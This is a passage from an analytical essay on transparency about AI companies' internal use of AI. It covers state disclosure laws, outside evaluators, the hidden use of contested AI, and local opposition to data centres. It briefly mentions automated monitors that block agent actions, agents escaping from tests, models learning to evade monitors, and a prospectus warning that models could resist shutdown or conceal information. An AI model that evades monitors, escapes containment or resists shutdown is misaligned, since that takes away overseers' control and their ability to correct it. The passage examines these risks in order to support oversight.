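Anthropic also published figures on supervision. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks each action before the agent takes it, and that month it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People look at about 50 of them. These figures show how much of the supervision is automated, but outsiders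 can't judge how well it works without knowing how many harmful actions both systems missed.

In a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 12 per cent where AI drove the research. Raj notes in *AI is now building AI* that the company itself warns that computing power is an imperfect measure of its attention to safety, because safety research can take a lot of time while needing less computing power than training a frontier model.

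OpenAI has announced a milestone rather than an index, claiming in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a human to intervene. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

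Nobody can tell from these announcements which company has automated more. One company could build a capable AI intern that its researchers seldom use. Another could have Claude lead a quarter of its work, mostly tasks that take much less than a few days.

### Why there is no independent series

An independent series of measurements would need several companies to measure the same thing in the same way, repeatedly, and let someone else check the results. Only the companies hold the code, experiment logs and staff messages needed for this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

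Public tests of AI models cannot replace evidence from inside AI companies, which Anthropic concludes is the only way to show how far AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly 100 per cent fifteen months later. Research requires this skill, but a company's own research might barely speed up if its scientists spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

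Outsiders can still look for indirect signs. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue and the price of computing power. He regards an upward curve in benchmark results as the clearest signal. The price of computing power might rise because better software makes each chip more useful, which would suggest rapid progress inside the laboratories, but a surge in ordinary customers would raise it too. Todd judges that AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. All of these signs also tend to appear late. An internal model can affect benchmark scores only once its maker releases it or something it helped to build.

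Anthropic plans to update its figures regularly, which would give outsiders a series of figures from one company. The company could still change the categories or the rating model and, unless the law required it to report, could stop publishing if the numbers became embarrassing.

### What the state laws require

No American law requires companies to publish how much of their research AI does. California's SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* summarizes the law's definition of that risk as "serious injury to more than 50 people" or $1 billion in damage. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Llama 3.1 exceeds the EU's threshold but not California's.

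AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the framework must cover risk from the internal use of models. Anyone can therefore read how a company plans to control models it has not released, except for passages it removes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

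SB 53 requires developers to send a summary of their risk assessments for internal models to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish these assessments, but legislators removed that requirement in 2025. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists can't obtain them through a records request. SB 53 also requires a public report on each new frontier model, but this doesn't apply to models that never leave the company.

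Incident reports are also confidential, and since the amendments, several kinds of incident must be reported only if they cause actual harm. An agent's harmless escape from a test may therefore go unreported. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, but few could notice one inside a laboratory.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees. The amendments removed contractors from the protection. An outside evaluator who works in a laboratory's offices for months could see as much as the staff do, but probably would not be protected as an employee.

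*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that this level of transparency is not enough. The law does hold companies to their own commitments, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, down from $10 million in the original bill. Either sum might be negligible to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would still notice the publicity.

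New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's SB 53. But it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California normally allows 15 days, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. California had dropped annual audits from SB 53 after Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that contained them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state proposals up to June 2026, finds that the strictest proposals failed and those close to companies' existing practices became law.

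The Illinois audits check compliance. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test it had promised to run on an internal model, but might find nothing wrong if the company ran the test and it was too easy. Federal rules could also displace some of these duties. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states let developers satisfy some requirements by following substantially equivalent federal standards.

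Supporters see the state laws as a way to gather evidence before anyone writes stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, argues that governments may entrench bad policies if they act early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives officials the means to check some of the results. The report recommends that California build its capacity for evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates its own development.

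Few people can do that checking, and AI companies compete to hire them. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. Another writer went to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a laboratory could sample the tasks that Claude supposedly led, ask the engineers what happened, and check whether the 26 per cent figure is accurate, which no survey or quarterly summary can do. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give people from several organisations access to processes, systems and data comparable to its own employees'. These evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the company's published measures. OpenAI has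 made a similar agreement with four firms.

What outsiders can see depends largely on who sets the terms of an evaluation. OpenAI, for example, chose which week METR and Redwood Research examined after the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator with an employee's access but no right to publish would inform the company and perhaps the government, but the public would learn only that an evaluation had taken place.

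Money is another concern. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article hostile to Anthropic, claims that the company is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the article objects that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. The two conflicts are quite different, because METR would not lose a client if it criticised Anthropic, whereas Accenture, on the article's figures, could lose $200 million a year. Companies pay for their own financial audits too, but a financial auditor has legal duties and answers to a regulator.

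The White House accord of September 2026 leaves that part out. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the companies' four commitments: to run internal controls, give a team the authority to enforce them, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the findings. Each company picks its own auditor, with no government licence required. The article favours this arrangement because it is flexible, and suggests that the FTC could punish a company that breaks a public promise. But another Cato article, *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, objects that it is unclear which agency should judge whether companies keep the commitments, or what would count as breaking them.

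| Information | Reaches the public | Reaches only officials or people the company admits |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for controlling internal models (SB 53) | Yes, with redactions | Full version stays with the company |
| Risk assessments of internal models (SB 53) | No | Summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incidents (SB 53) | Anonymised totals from 2027 | Individual reports to the same office |
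| Share of research that AI leads | Anthropic's own figures | Underlying work records, open to embedded evaluators if Anthropic keeps its pledge |
| Audits under the White House accord | No clear duty to publish | Reports to a committee of the company's board |

### The case for secrecy

Some of this information would be dangerous to publish. If Anthropic described exactly which actions its monitor blocks, someone with an employee's stolen password could avoid them. A future model might also learn to avoid them, since companies train models on text from the internet. A detailed report on how an agent escaped from a test could teach others to do the same before every laboratory had fixed the weakness.

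Companies also have commercial reasons for confidentiality. Competitors could work out where to invest if they knew how a laboratory divides its computing power and which research tasks it has automated. Officials may also learn more from confidential reports, because a company that expects its report to be publicized will have its lawyers remove anything awkward. The legislators who kept the internal-use summaries private may have expected franker ones as a result.

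These arguments are much stronger for technical detail than for totals. A rival learns little about Anthropic's methods from the figure of 26 per cent, and Anthropic published it although no law required it to. The company may have benefited, because a figure that is alarming to safety researchers is also good advertising for Claude among business customers. Companies might be less willing to volunteer figures that only make them look bad, such as how many harmful actions their monitors missed, so requiring them to report regularly would matter most for those figures.

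Securities law already forces companies to publish some things they might prefer to keep quiet. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* relays a Reuters account of the draft prospectus, in which the company warns investors that its models could "resist shutdown" or "conceal or manipulate information". A prospectus describes what might happen, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, and needn't disclose how often similar things have already happened.

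The redaction rule is harder to enforce than it looks, because the company decides what counts as a trade secret. SB 53 requires the company to describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as the concerns that justify the redaction allow, and to keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether the company had hidden a security weakness or only something embarrassing, but readers of the published version can't.

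John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends required disclosure in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSET also favours more transparency, if governments design it thoughtfully. Each laboratory could publicly report the same few aggregate figures, such as the share of research that AI leads and the share of its code that a person reads, and let evaluators see the underlying records. This would show the public how fast automation was advancing while revealing almost nothing about the safeguards to attackers.

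The only regular official publication currently planned is about accidents. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it learns of, without naming the companies. So few companies are large enough to be covered that the office may have to leave out most of the detail to keep them anonymous.

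## How contested uses move out of sight

Displacement, in which distrust pushes a contested use out of sight, takes at least four forms. Concealment means continuing to use AI without telling anyone. Relabelling means keeping the same software but calling it advisory because a human signs off on the result. Outsourcing means getting a banned tool's output from another body that is still allowed to use it. Relocation means selling businesses or governments something that consumers would not accept. Researchers have run experiments on concealment, while the evidence on the other three comes from audits, police records and the histories of particular companies.

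### Workers who keep quiet

Workers have a good reason to hide their use of AI, because admitting it makes other people trust them less. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives the size of the loss in three cases. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less when they learned he had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when advertisements disclosed the use of AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less.

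Trust fell even when people said that AI had only proofread their work, or that a human had reviewed it. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and by more than algorithm aversion alone could explain. Schilke and Reimann think people see using AI as less legitimate than the accepted way of doing the job.

Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the use of AI, so staying silent is risky. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 16 per cent and exposure lowers it by 24 per cent (the second figure is invented). Staying silent then loses less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below two in three. For a paragraph in a routine report, the chance is probably much lower.

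The penalty also applies when the work is equally good. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers who read identical code rated an engineer's competence 9 per cent lower on average if they believed the engineer had used AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found in four experiments with 4,439 people that AI users both expect and receive worse judgments of their competence and motivation.

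Not every audience reacts this way. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) tested news articles on 40 readers and found that trust fell only when the disclosure was detailed. With a one-line notice, readers checked sources more often but trusted the article no less, though a study this small could easily miss a modest effect. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews other news studies that found similar drops in trust, but notes that in advertising, disclosure sometimes raised trust and sometimes lowered it.

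Surveys suggest that hiding AI use is common, though the estimates vary with the question. In a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG, 57 per cent of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own. EMARKETER's *AI at work* describes a 2025 survey by the software company Ivanti in which 32 per cent kept their use secret from employers. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports that two-thirds of office professionals told PagerDuty, another software company, that they had worked with AI tools they thought were not permitted.

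Distrust is only one reason workers hide their AI use. Among those who hid it in Ivanti's survey, 36 per cent liked having a "secret advantage", while 24 per cent mentioned negative public perception of AI. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* reports that workers under 29 mostly feared being judged or seen as cutting corners, whereas older workers felt no need to mention it. Fear of dismissal matters too. *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI* (Caldwell, 2026) cites an April 2026 survey of 1,000 American employees, in which 62.8 per cent of those worried about layoffs had never told their manager that AI was doing the work. The share was 74.3 per cent at companies that had already made layoffs.

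Workers may be hiding their use of AI less often. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,037 American workers by WalkMe, which sells software to help companies adopt AI. The share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7 per cent in 2025 to 32.5 per cent in 2026. If AI is losing its stigma at work, people have less reason to hide using it. But the survey relies on workers' willingness to confess, which may also have changed.

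Settled rules might reduce concealment further. An employee interviewed for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) would not admit to using AI every day while her employer's policies were still in draft. She thought everyone used it "but no one is saying it to each other". Her managers therefore couldn't tell which work to check for mistakes typical of AI.

Distrust also makes people use AI less. In the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers who knew that an evaluator would see how often they took an AI system's recommendations relied on the AI less, and their performance suffered. Their caution made sense, because evaluators penalised taking three extra AI recommendations slightly more than giving one wrong answer. Workers may therefore cut back on AI only where their employer can see them using it, and otherwise use it as much as before in secret.

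### Software that only advises

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to have certain hiring software independently tested for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. It covers only software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's.

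An employer can therefore move software outside the law without changing the software. The law applies if a bank gives an applicant's software score a weight of 40 per cent and her CV and interview 30 per cent each. If the bank weights all three equally, the law no longer applies, even if most of the same people still get the jobs. Two employers with identical software can have different duties, and a rejected applicant can't tell which duties the employer had.

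To test how the law worked, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would for *Null Compliance* (2024). Eighteen employers (about 5 per cent) had posted bias audits and 13 (about 3 per cent) had posted notices to applicants. The others may have broken the law, used no such software, decided that theirs fell outside the rules, or sent notices by email. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds nothing and can't tell whether the employer had anything to publish.

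A longer search found little more. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours over more than a year and found 116 audits, which covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but not all such software ranks people or falls under the law.

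The published results are suspiciously good. Audits report an *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 per cent of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The software may be fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. An employer risks a fine of up to $1,500 a day for breaking the city's law, but publishing a bad ratio could give rejected applicants evidence for a much more expensive discrimination case.

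In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same group. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the responsible agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

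All 32 companies had published audits, so the comparison leaves out employers that had placed themselves outside the law's scope. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to look for violations that nobody had complained about.

None of this proves that any employer reduced its software's role on paper to escape the law. Tesla is a better-documented case of a company using a human's role to keep a product outside stricter rules. In letters to the California DMV in 2020, the company described its "Full Self-Driving" software as driver assistance because a person had to watch the road and take over when necessary. Under that label, the software didn't need an autonomous-vehicle permit and stayed outside the state's system for monitoring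 driverless cars, even though it operated openly on public streets.

### Searches by another police department

Austin, Texas, banned its police from using facial recognition in June 2020, during the protests that followed George Floyd's murder. The city council anticipated outsourcing, so it also prohibited the use of "information obtained" from the technology. But police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, had access to Clearview AI. MacMillan (2024), who reviewed police documents for the Washington Post, found that Austin officers received the results of at least 13 searches from Leander between May 2022 and January 2024, and had explicitly asked for at least six. One Austin detective introduced himself to a Leander officer by saying that colleagues in the robbery unit had recommended the officer.

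San Francisco's police asked outside agencies for at least five searches after the city's 2019 ban, and none produced a match. The department admits that the requests broke city law, but the city did not penalize it. Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney, alleges that officers also circulated suspects' photographs to other agencies, hoping someone would run a search without being asked. The department calls this allegation a conspiracy theory.

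Bans on police facial recognition often still let police use it indirectly. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) examined 17 such bans. In 2020, a Pittsburgh councillor called his city's ban "window dressing" because police could still run searches through Pennsylvania's state government.

Only 13 searches are known, however. New York's police, who have no such ban, made 9,850 facial recognition requests in 2019 with about 36,000 officers. At the same rate, Austin's roughly 1,500 officers would have made about 680 in the 20 months that the documents cover. The known searches are about 2 per cent of that. Many others may have left no record, and New York may use the technology unusually often, but the ban probably prevented far more searches than it displaced.

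The displaced searches may still have been worse than legal ones. Clearview's chief executive warned customers that sharing results with untrained people could lead to more mistakes, and at least seven innocent Americans have said in lawsuits that facial recognition contributed to their wrongful arrests. Defendants would also find it harder to challenge a search the department was not supposed to make. San Francisco's five requests became public because the city requires an annual report on surveillance technology. Austin's became public because journalists obtained documents through records requests and confidential sources.

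### From private customers to the state

Clearview used to serve private users as well as public agencies. Its early users included investors and their friends, one of whom photographed his daughter's date in a restaurant and used the app to identify him. Employees of large shops and banks also tried it. After journalists exposed the company in 2020, it faced public anger and lawsuits, and said it would stop serving private customers.

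The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under an Illinois law that protects biometric data. In the 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to give most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database of faces. It could still sell to federal agencies and to police outside Illinois.

Members of the public could no longer use the database to identify strangers, but institutions that can arrest and deport people still could. This is a clear case of relocation, although police were already customers before the private customers left. The wider market also remains, since people can still pay to search for faces on another website, PimEyes.

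Google began selling Google Glass, its camera-equipped glasses, to early buyers in 2013, and some bars banned them because customers feared being filmed. Google withdrew the consumer version in 2015 and introduced one for factories and warehouses two years later. The move was only partly due to distrust, since the price and limited functions had also put consumers off. Warehouse workers may have little say about wearing the cameras, whereas bars could ban them.

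### The nuclear test ban

Fear of radioactive fallout helped produce a much larger displacement. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. By the end of the decade, scientists in St Louis were collecting children's baby teeth to measure radioactive strontium from nuclear tests. Parents could see what testing might do to their own families, and protests spread.

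The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. Public fear was one reason for the treaty, along with the Cuban missile crisis and a wish to stop more countries from building bombs. Underground tests stayed legal partly because the governments couldn't agree on inspections. Fallout crosses borders and anyone with the right instruments can measure it, but a small underground explosion was hard to tell from an earthquake without visiting the site.

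The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended atmospheric testing by its three original parties, although France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. Fallout declined sharply. But the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground, and used them to develop new warheads. The historian Paul Boyer has argued that the treaty helped turn Americans from activism to apathy about nuclear weapons, because it removed the danger they could most easily picture.

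In the earlier model's terms, *d*, the share of suppressed activity that reappears, was at least 1 for testing. For fallout, *m*, the relative risk of that activity, was close to zero because the rock usually contained the radiation, so the test ban worked very well. For nuclear war, *m* was probably about 1, since testing a warhead underground does not make it less destructive. The ban may still have reduced the risk of war indirectly, by showing that the two sides could reach agreements and by preparing the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

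### Whether the hidden channel is more dangerous

Most of the AI cases concern ordinary harms. An employee who secretly pastes customer records into a chatbot may cause a data breach, and an unfair hiring score may keep someone from getting a job. Neither is a step towards mass deaths or loss of control over AI. Clearview's case is closer to catastrophic risk, because surveillance tools can help a government hold on to power, but nothing suggests that the company's move away from private customers made a catastrophe more likely.

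Military AI offers a more serious example. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract, and the work continued at other companies, including Palantir, where staff were less likely to resist it. But the protesters were employees, not the general public, and the change of contractor doesn't show that the software became more dangerous.

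The worry with frontier models is that public hostility could make companies delay releases while they keep using the models themselves. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release while its staff had access, but it did so because of the model's hacking ability, apparently not because of public distrust. To show this kind of displacement, researchers would need records of a release postponed because of public opposition and evidence that internal use continued or grew, and no documented case provides both.

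Distrust can also end a use completely. In 2020, after school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set A-level grades, which decide many university places. The model lowered about 39 per cent of the grades teachers recommended. Students protested outside the Department for Education, and within days the government abandoned the model and accepted the teachers' grades wherever they were higher.

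The model didn't reappear in secret, because every student knew her own grade and the government already had the teachers' grades to use instead. Switching to them raised grades sharply and left some universities with more qualified applicants than places. It would be much harder to stop a laboratory from using AI for its research, because outsiders couldn't check whether it had stopped, and going back to human researchers would slow it down while its competitors kept using AI.

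## Data centres and revenue as shared brakes

Outsiders can't check what a laboratory does with its models, but they can see the data centres that run them. Public chatbots and internal research need the same chips and electricity, and largely the same money pays for both. A town that refuses a data centre because of the noise, or a customer who cancels a subscription, could therefore slow research that neither has heard of. This effect doesn't depend on anyone fearing frontier AI, so it is a serious objection to the premise that distrust of visible uses does little to restrain low-visibility ones. In the earlier model, which used invented figures, a shortage that cut every use by a tenth removed about three times as much risk as distrust of particular uses did.

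### Why people oppose data centres

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of US adults opposed new data centres in their area in February and March 2026, and 21 per cent supported them. By June and July, opposition had reached 61 per cent and support had fallen to 14 per cent, according to the centre's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026). Ninety-three per cent of the first sample answered again, so most of the rise in opposition came from people changing their minds.

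Their opinion of AI hardly changed. The share who expected it to harm the country over the next ten years went from 42 to 39 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Frequent AI users were also nearly as likely to oppose local data centres (60 per cent) as people who had not used AI in the past month (64 per cent). Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* finds that opponents mostly complain about electricity bills, water, noise, property values and lost green space. Someone with those complaints would object just as much to a data centre that wasn't used for AI.

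Much of this opposition therefore does not come from distrust of AI, though it can still slow AI. It may also be easier to buy off. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) describes Meta's agreement to buy 7 gigawatts (GW) of power in Louisiana, which the utility claims will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. If such deals satisfy the neighbours, their opposition will stop slowing AI even if they trust it no more than before.

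### What the counts include

Heatmap Pro, a data service, counted 25 data centre projects that developers cancelled after local opposition in 2025, up from six in 2024, and the 2025 projects would have used at least 4.7 GW, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Heatmap News' *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) reported a record number of cancellations in the first quarter of 2026. By the end of September, the projects cancelled that year represented at least $260 billion in planned investment, half of it cancelled in the previous three months, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Heatmap considers this an undercount because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment.

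Another firm, Relae, put the July-to-September total at $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's figure for the same months. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives Relae's breakdown of 16 projects. Local governments formally rejected seven and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. A developer who withdraws after protests may also have failed to find a tenant or a power supply, so those five are weaker evidence that opposition was the cause.

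Data Center Watch counts delayed projects together with blocked ones. For 2025 it counted at least 48 projects worth $156 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion for the first quarter, and the second-quarter total was 45 projects worth $68 billion. These totals are a poor measure of how much capacity is permanently lost. In the organisation's first report, which covered two years, delays made up $46 billion of the $64 billion total.

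The $260 billion of cancelled projects isn't directly comparable to the more than $800 billion that large technology companies expect to spend on data centres and AI in 2026. The larger figure covers one year, while the cancelled sum is what developers said they would spend, possibly over several years, on projects they might never have financed. Power capacity is a better comparison. Projects totalling 4.7 GW were cancelled in 2025, while developers planned to finish 16 GW in 2026, according to Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*.

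Many of those projects were going to be late anyway. The research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 per cent of them to be delayed, because of power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as well as opposition. In February, up to 11 GW of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). A year-long planning dispute adds no delay if the developer would have spent that year waiting for transformers.

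### The Texas pause

*Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites a CNN figure that about a quarter of the planned American AI build-out is in Texas. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main grid, and the grid's operator, ERCOT, stopped approving connections until the audit was done. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that large users had asked for 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand. About 90 per cent of that was for data centres. Abbott said this threatened the grid's reliability, and complained that some data centres had not answered a state survey about their water and power use.

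In September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits. Campaigners noticed in October that it was still clearing some construction permits, and the regulator then suspended those and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a stricter moratorium. The regulator resumed processing permits later that month, although ERCOT had not yet published its findings. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, soon received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

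ERCOT is due to finish the audit on 10 December and present it a week later. It has also asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers. By 3 December only six were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). So far the pause has held up new grid connections for about four months. Building continued on sites that already had approval, including the Stargate data centre in Abilene, which serves OpenAI.

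Hinojosa could make the delay much longer. She takes office on 19 January and plans to block approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents, according to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026). But Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* reports that she does not think she can stop projects that already have approval. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites estimates of 25 GW under construction in the state, 4.6 GW with permits, and 90 GW that developers have only announced or submitted for grid studies. Her moratorium would apply to the 90 GW, some of which developers will never build, but not to the other 30 GW or so, which AI companies are likely to use first.

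### Whether projects stop or move

Abbott's order might not cover data centres in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or those that generate all their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A day after the order, Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers in a hurry to consider starting up without a grid connection. Long waits for the grid had already made this attractive, and S&P Global reports that about 55 GW of new power capacity beside data centres is in the early stages of construction in North America.

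A data centre with its own gas plant can avoid a grid regulator's scrutiny, but it exposes its neighbours to fumes. Tom's Hardware reports that 59 unpermitted gas turbines powered Musk's Colossus 2 data centre and released thousands of tons of pollutants in Mississippi.

Local refusal doesn't always stop a project either. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began within weeks, Fortune reports. The site is part of OpenAI's Stargate programme.

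The published counts don't show what a developer does after a cancellation. If the developer builds the same data centre in the next county, the project appears once as a cancellation and again as new construction. The computers pose about the same risk in either county, so if half the cancelled capacity is built elsewhere, the reduction in risk roughly halves.

More efficient software can also make up for a shortage of computing power. Stix and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a company with a tenth less computing power than it planned would reach the same performance just over a month late, and one with a quarter less would be about three months late. The actual delay would probably be longer, because researchers need computing power to find those efficiencies.

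### Whether customers or researchers go short

A laboratory that runs short of computing power has to decide how to divide the shortfall between research and customers. Suppose it has 100 units, with 60 for research and 40 for customers, and loses 10. If it takes all 10 from customers, their service shrinks by a quarter and research doesn't slow. If it takes all 10 from research, researchers lose a sixth of their computing power.

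There is evidence that shortages of computing power affect both customers and research. In August 2025 Anthropic put weekly limits on how much its subscribers could use Claude, so heavy users had to wait or pay more. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said that the company took computing power away from research when ChatGPT's new image generator became unexpectedly popular in March 2025. Research is also hard to protect from shortages because it uses so much computing power. Epoch AI estimated that it accounted for about $5 billion of the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI spent on computing in 2024.

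These cases suggest that a sudden surge in demand hurts research, because experiments can wait and paying customers may leave. In a shortage that lasts for years, the company has time to raise prices and restrict free accounts, which bring in little money. It also has more reason to protect research as its models do more of that work, because the chips serving customers could run AI researchers instead. A lasting shortage caused by opposition to data centres might therefore slow public chatbots first, the opposite of what the objection requires.

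A shortage of computing power would also affect universities and small companies more than the largest laboratories, which have reserved capacity years ahead. Universities and small companies rent what is left at that month's price, and some of the people priced out would be safety researchers.

### What a fall in consumer income would do

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic regularly publishes a breakdown of its income, though the prospectuses for their planned share sales should contain one. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in October 2024 that about 75 per cent of revenue came from consumers. Anthropic said in 2025 that about 80 per cent of its revenue came from businesses, which include developers who build its models into their own products. Both figures are dated because the companies have grown so quickly, and OpenAI has since sold much more to businesses.

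Consumers who distrust AI can therefore do more damage to OpenAI than to Anthropic. To see how much, suppose two companies each have revenue of 100, of which consumers supply 75 at the first and 20 at the second. Those shares are close to the published ones, but the other numbers are invented. Each company spends 50 on serving customers, 80 on research and 20 on everything else, and investors cover the shortfall of 50.

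If consumer income falls by 20 per cent, the first company loses 15 in revenue and the second loses 4. Serving the lost customers cost half of what they paid, so the net losses are 7.5 and 2. A company that has leased its computers for years can't save that money, but it can give the idle machines to its researchers, who gain computing worth about as much. The effect on research then depends on the investors.

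| What happens after the fall | Cut in research, 75% consumer revenue | Cut in research, 20% consumer revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Investors cover the loss | 0% | 0% |
| Research absorbs the whole loss | 9.4% | 2.5% |
| Research absorbs the loss, and investors withdraw a fifth of their money | 21.9% | 15% |

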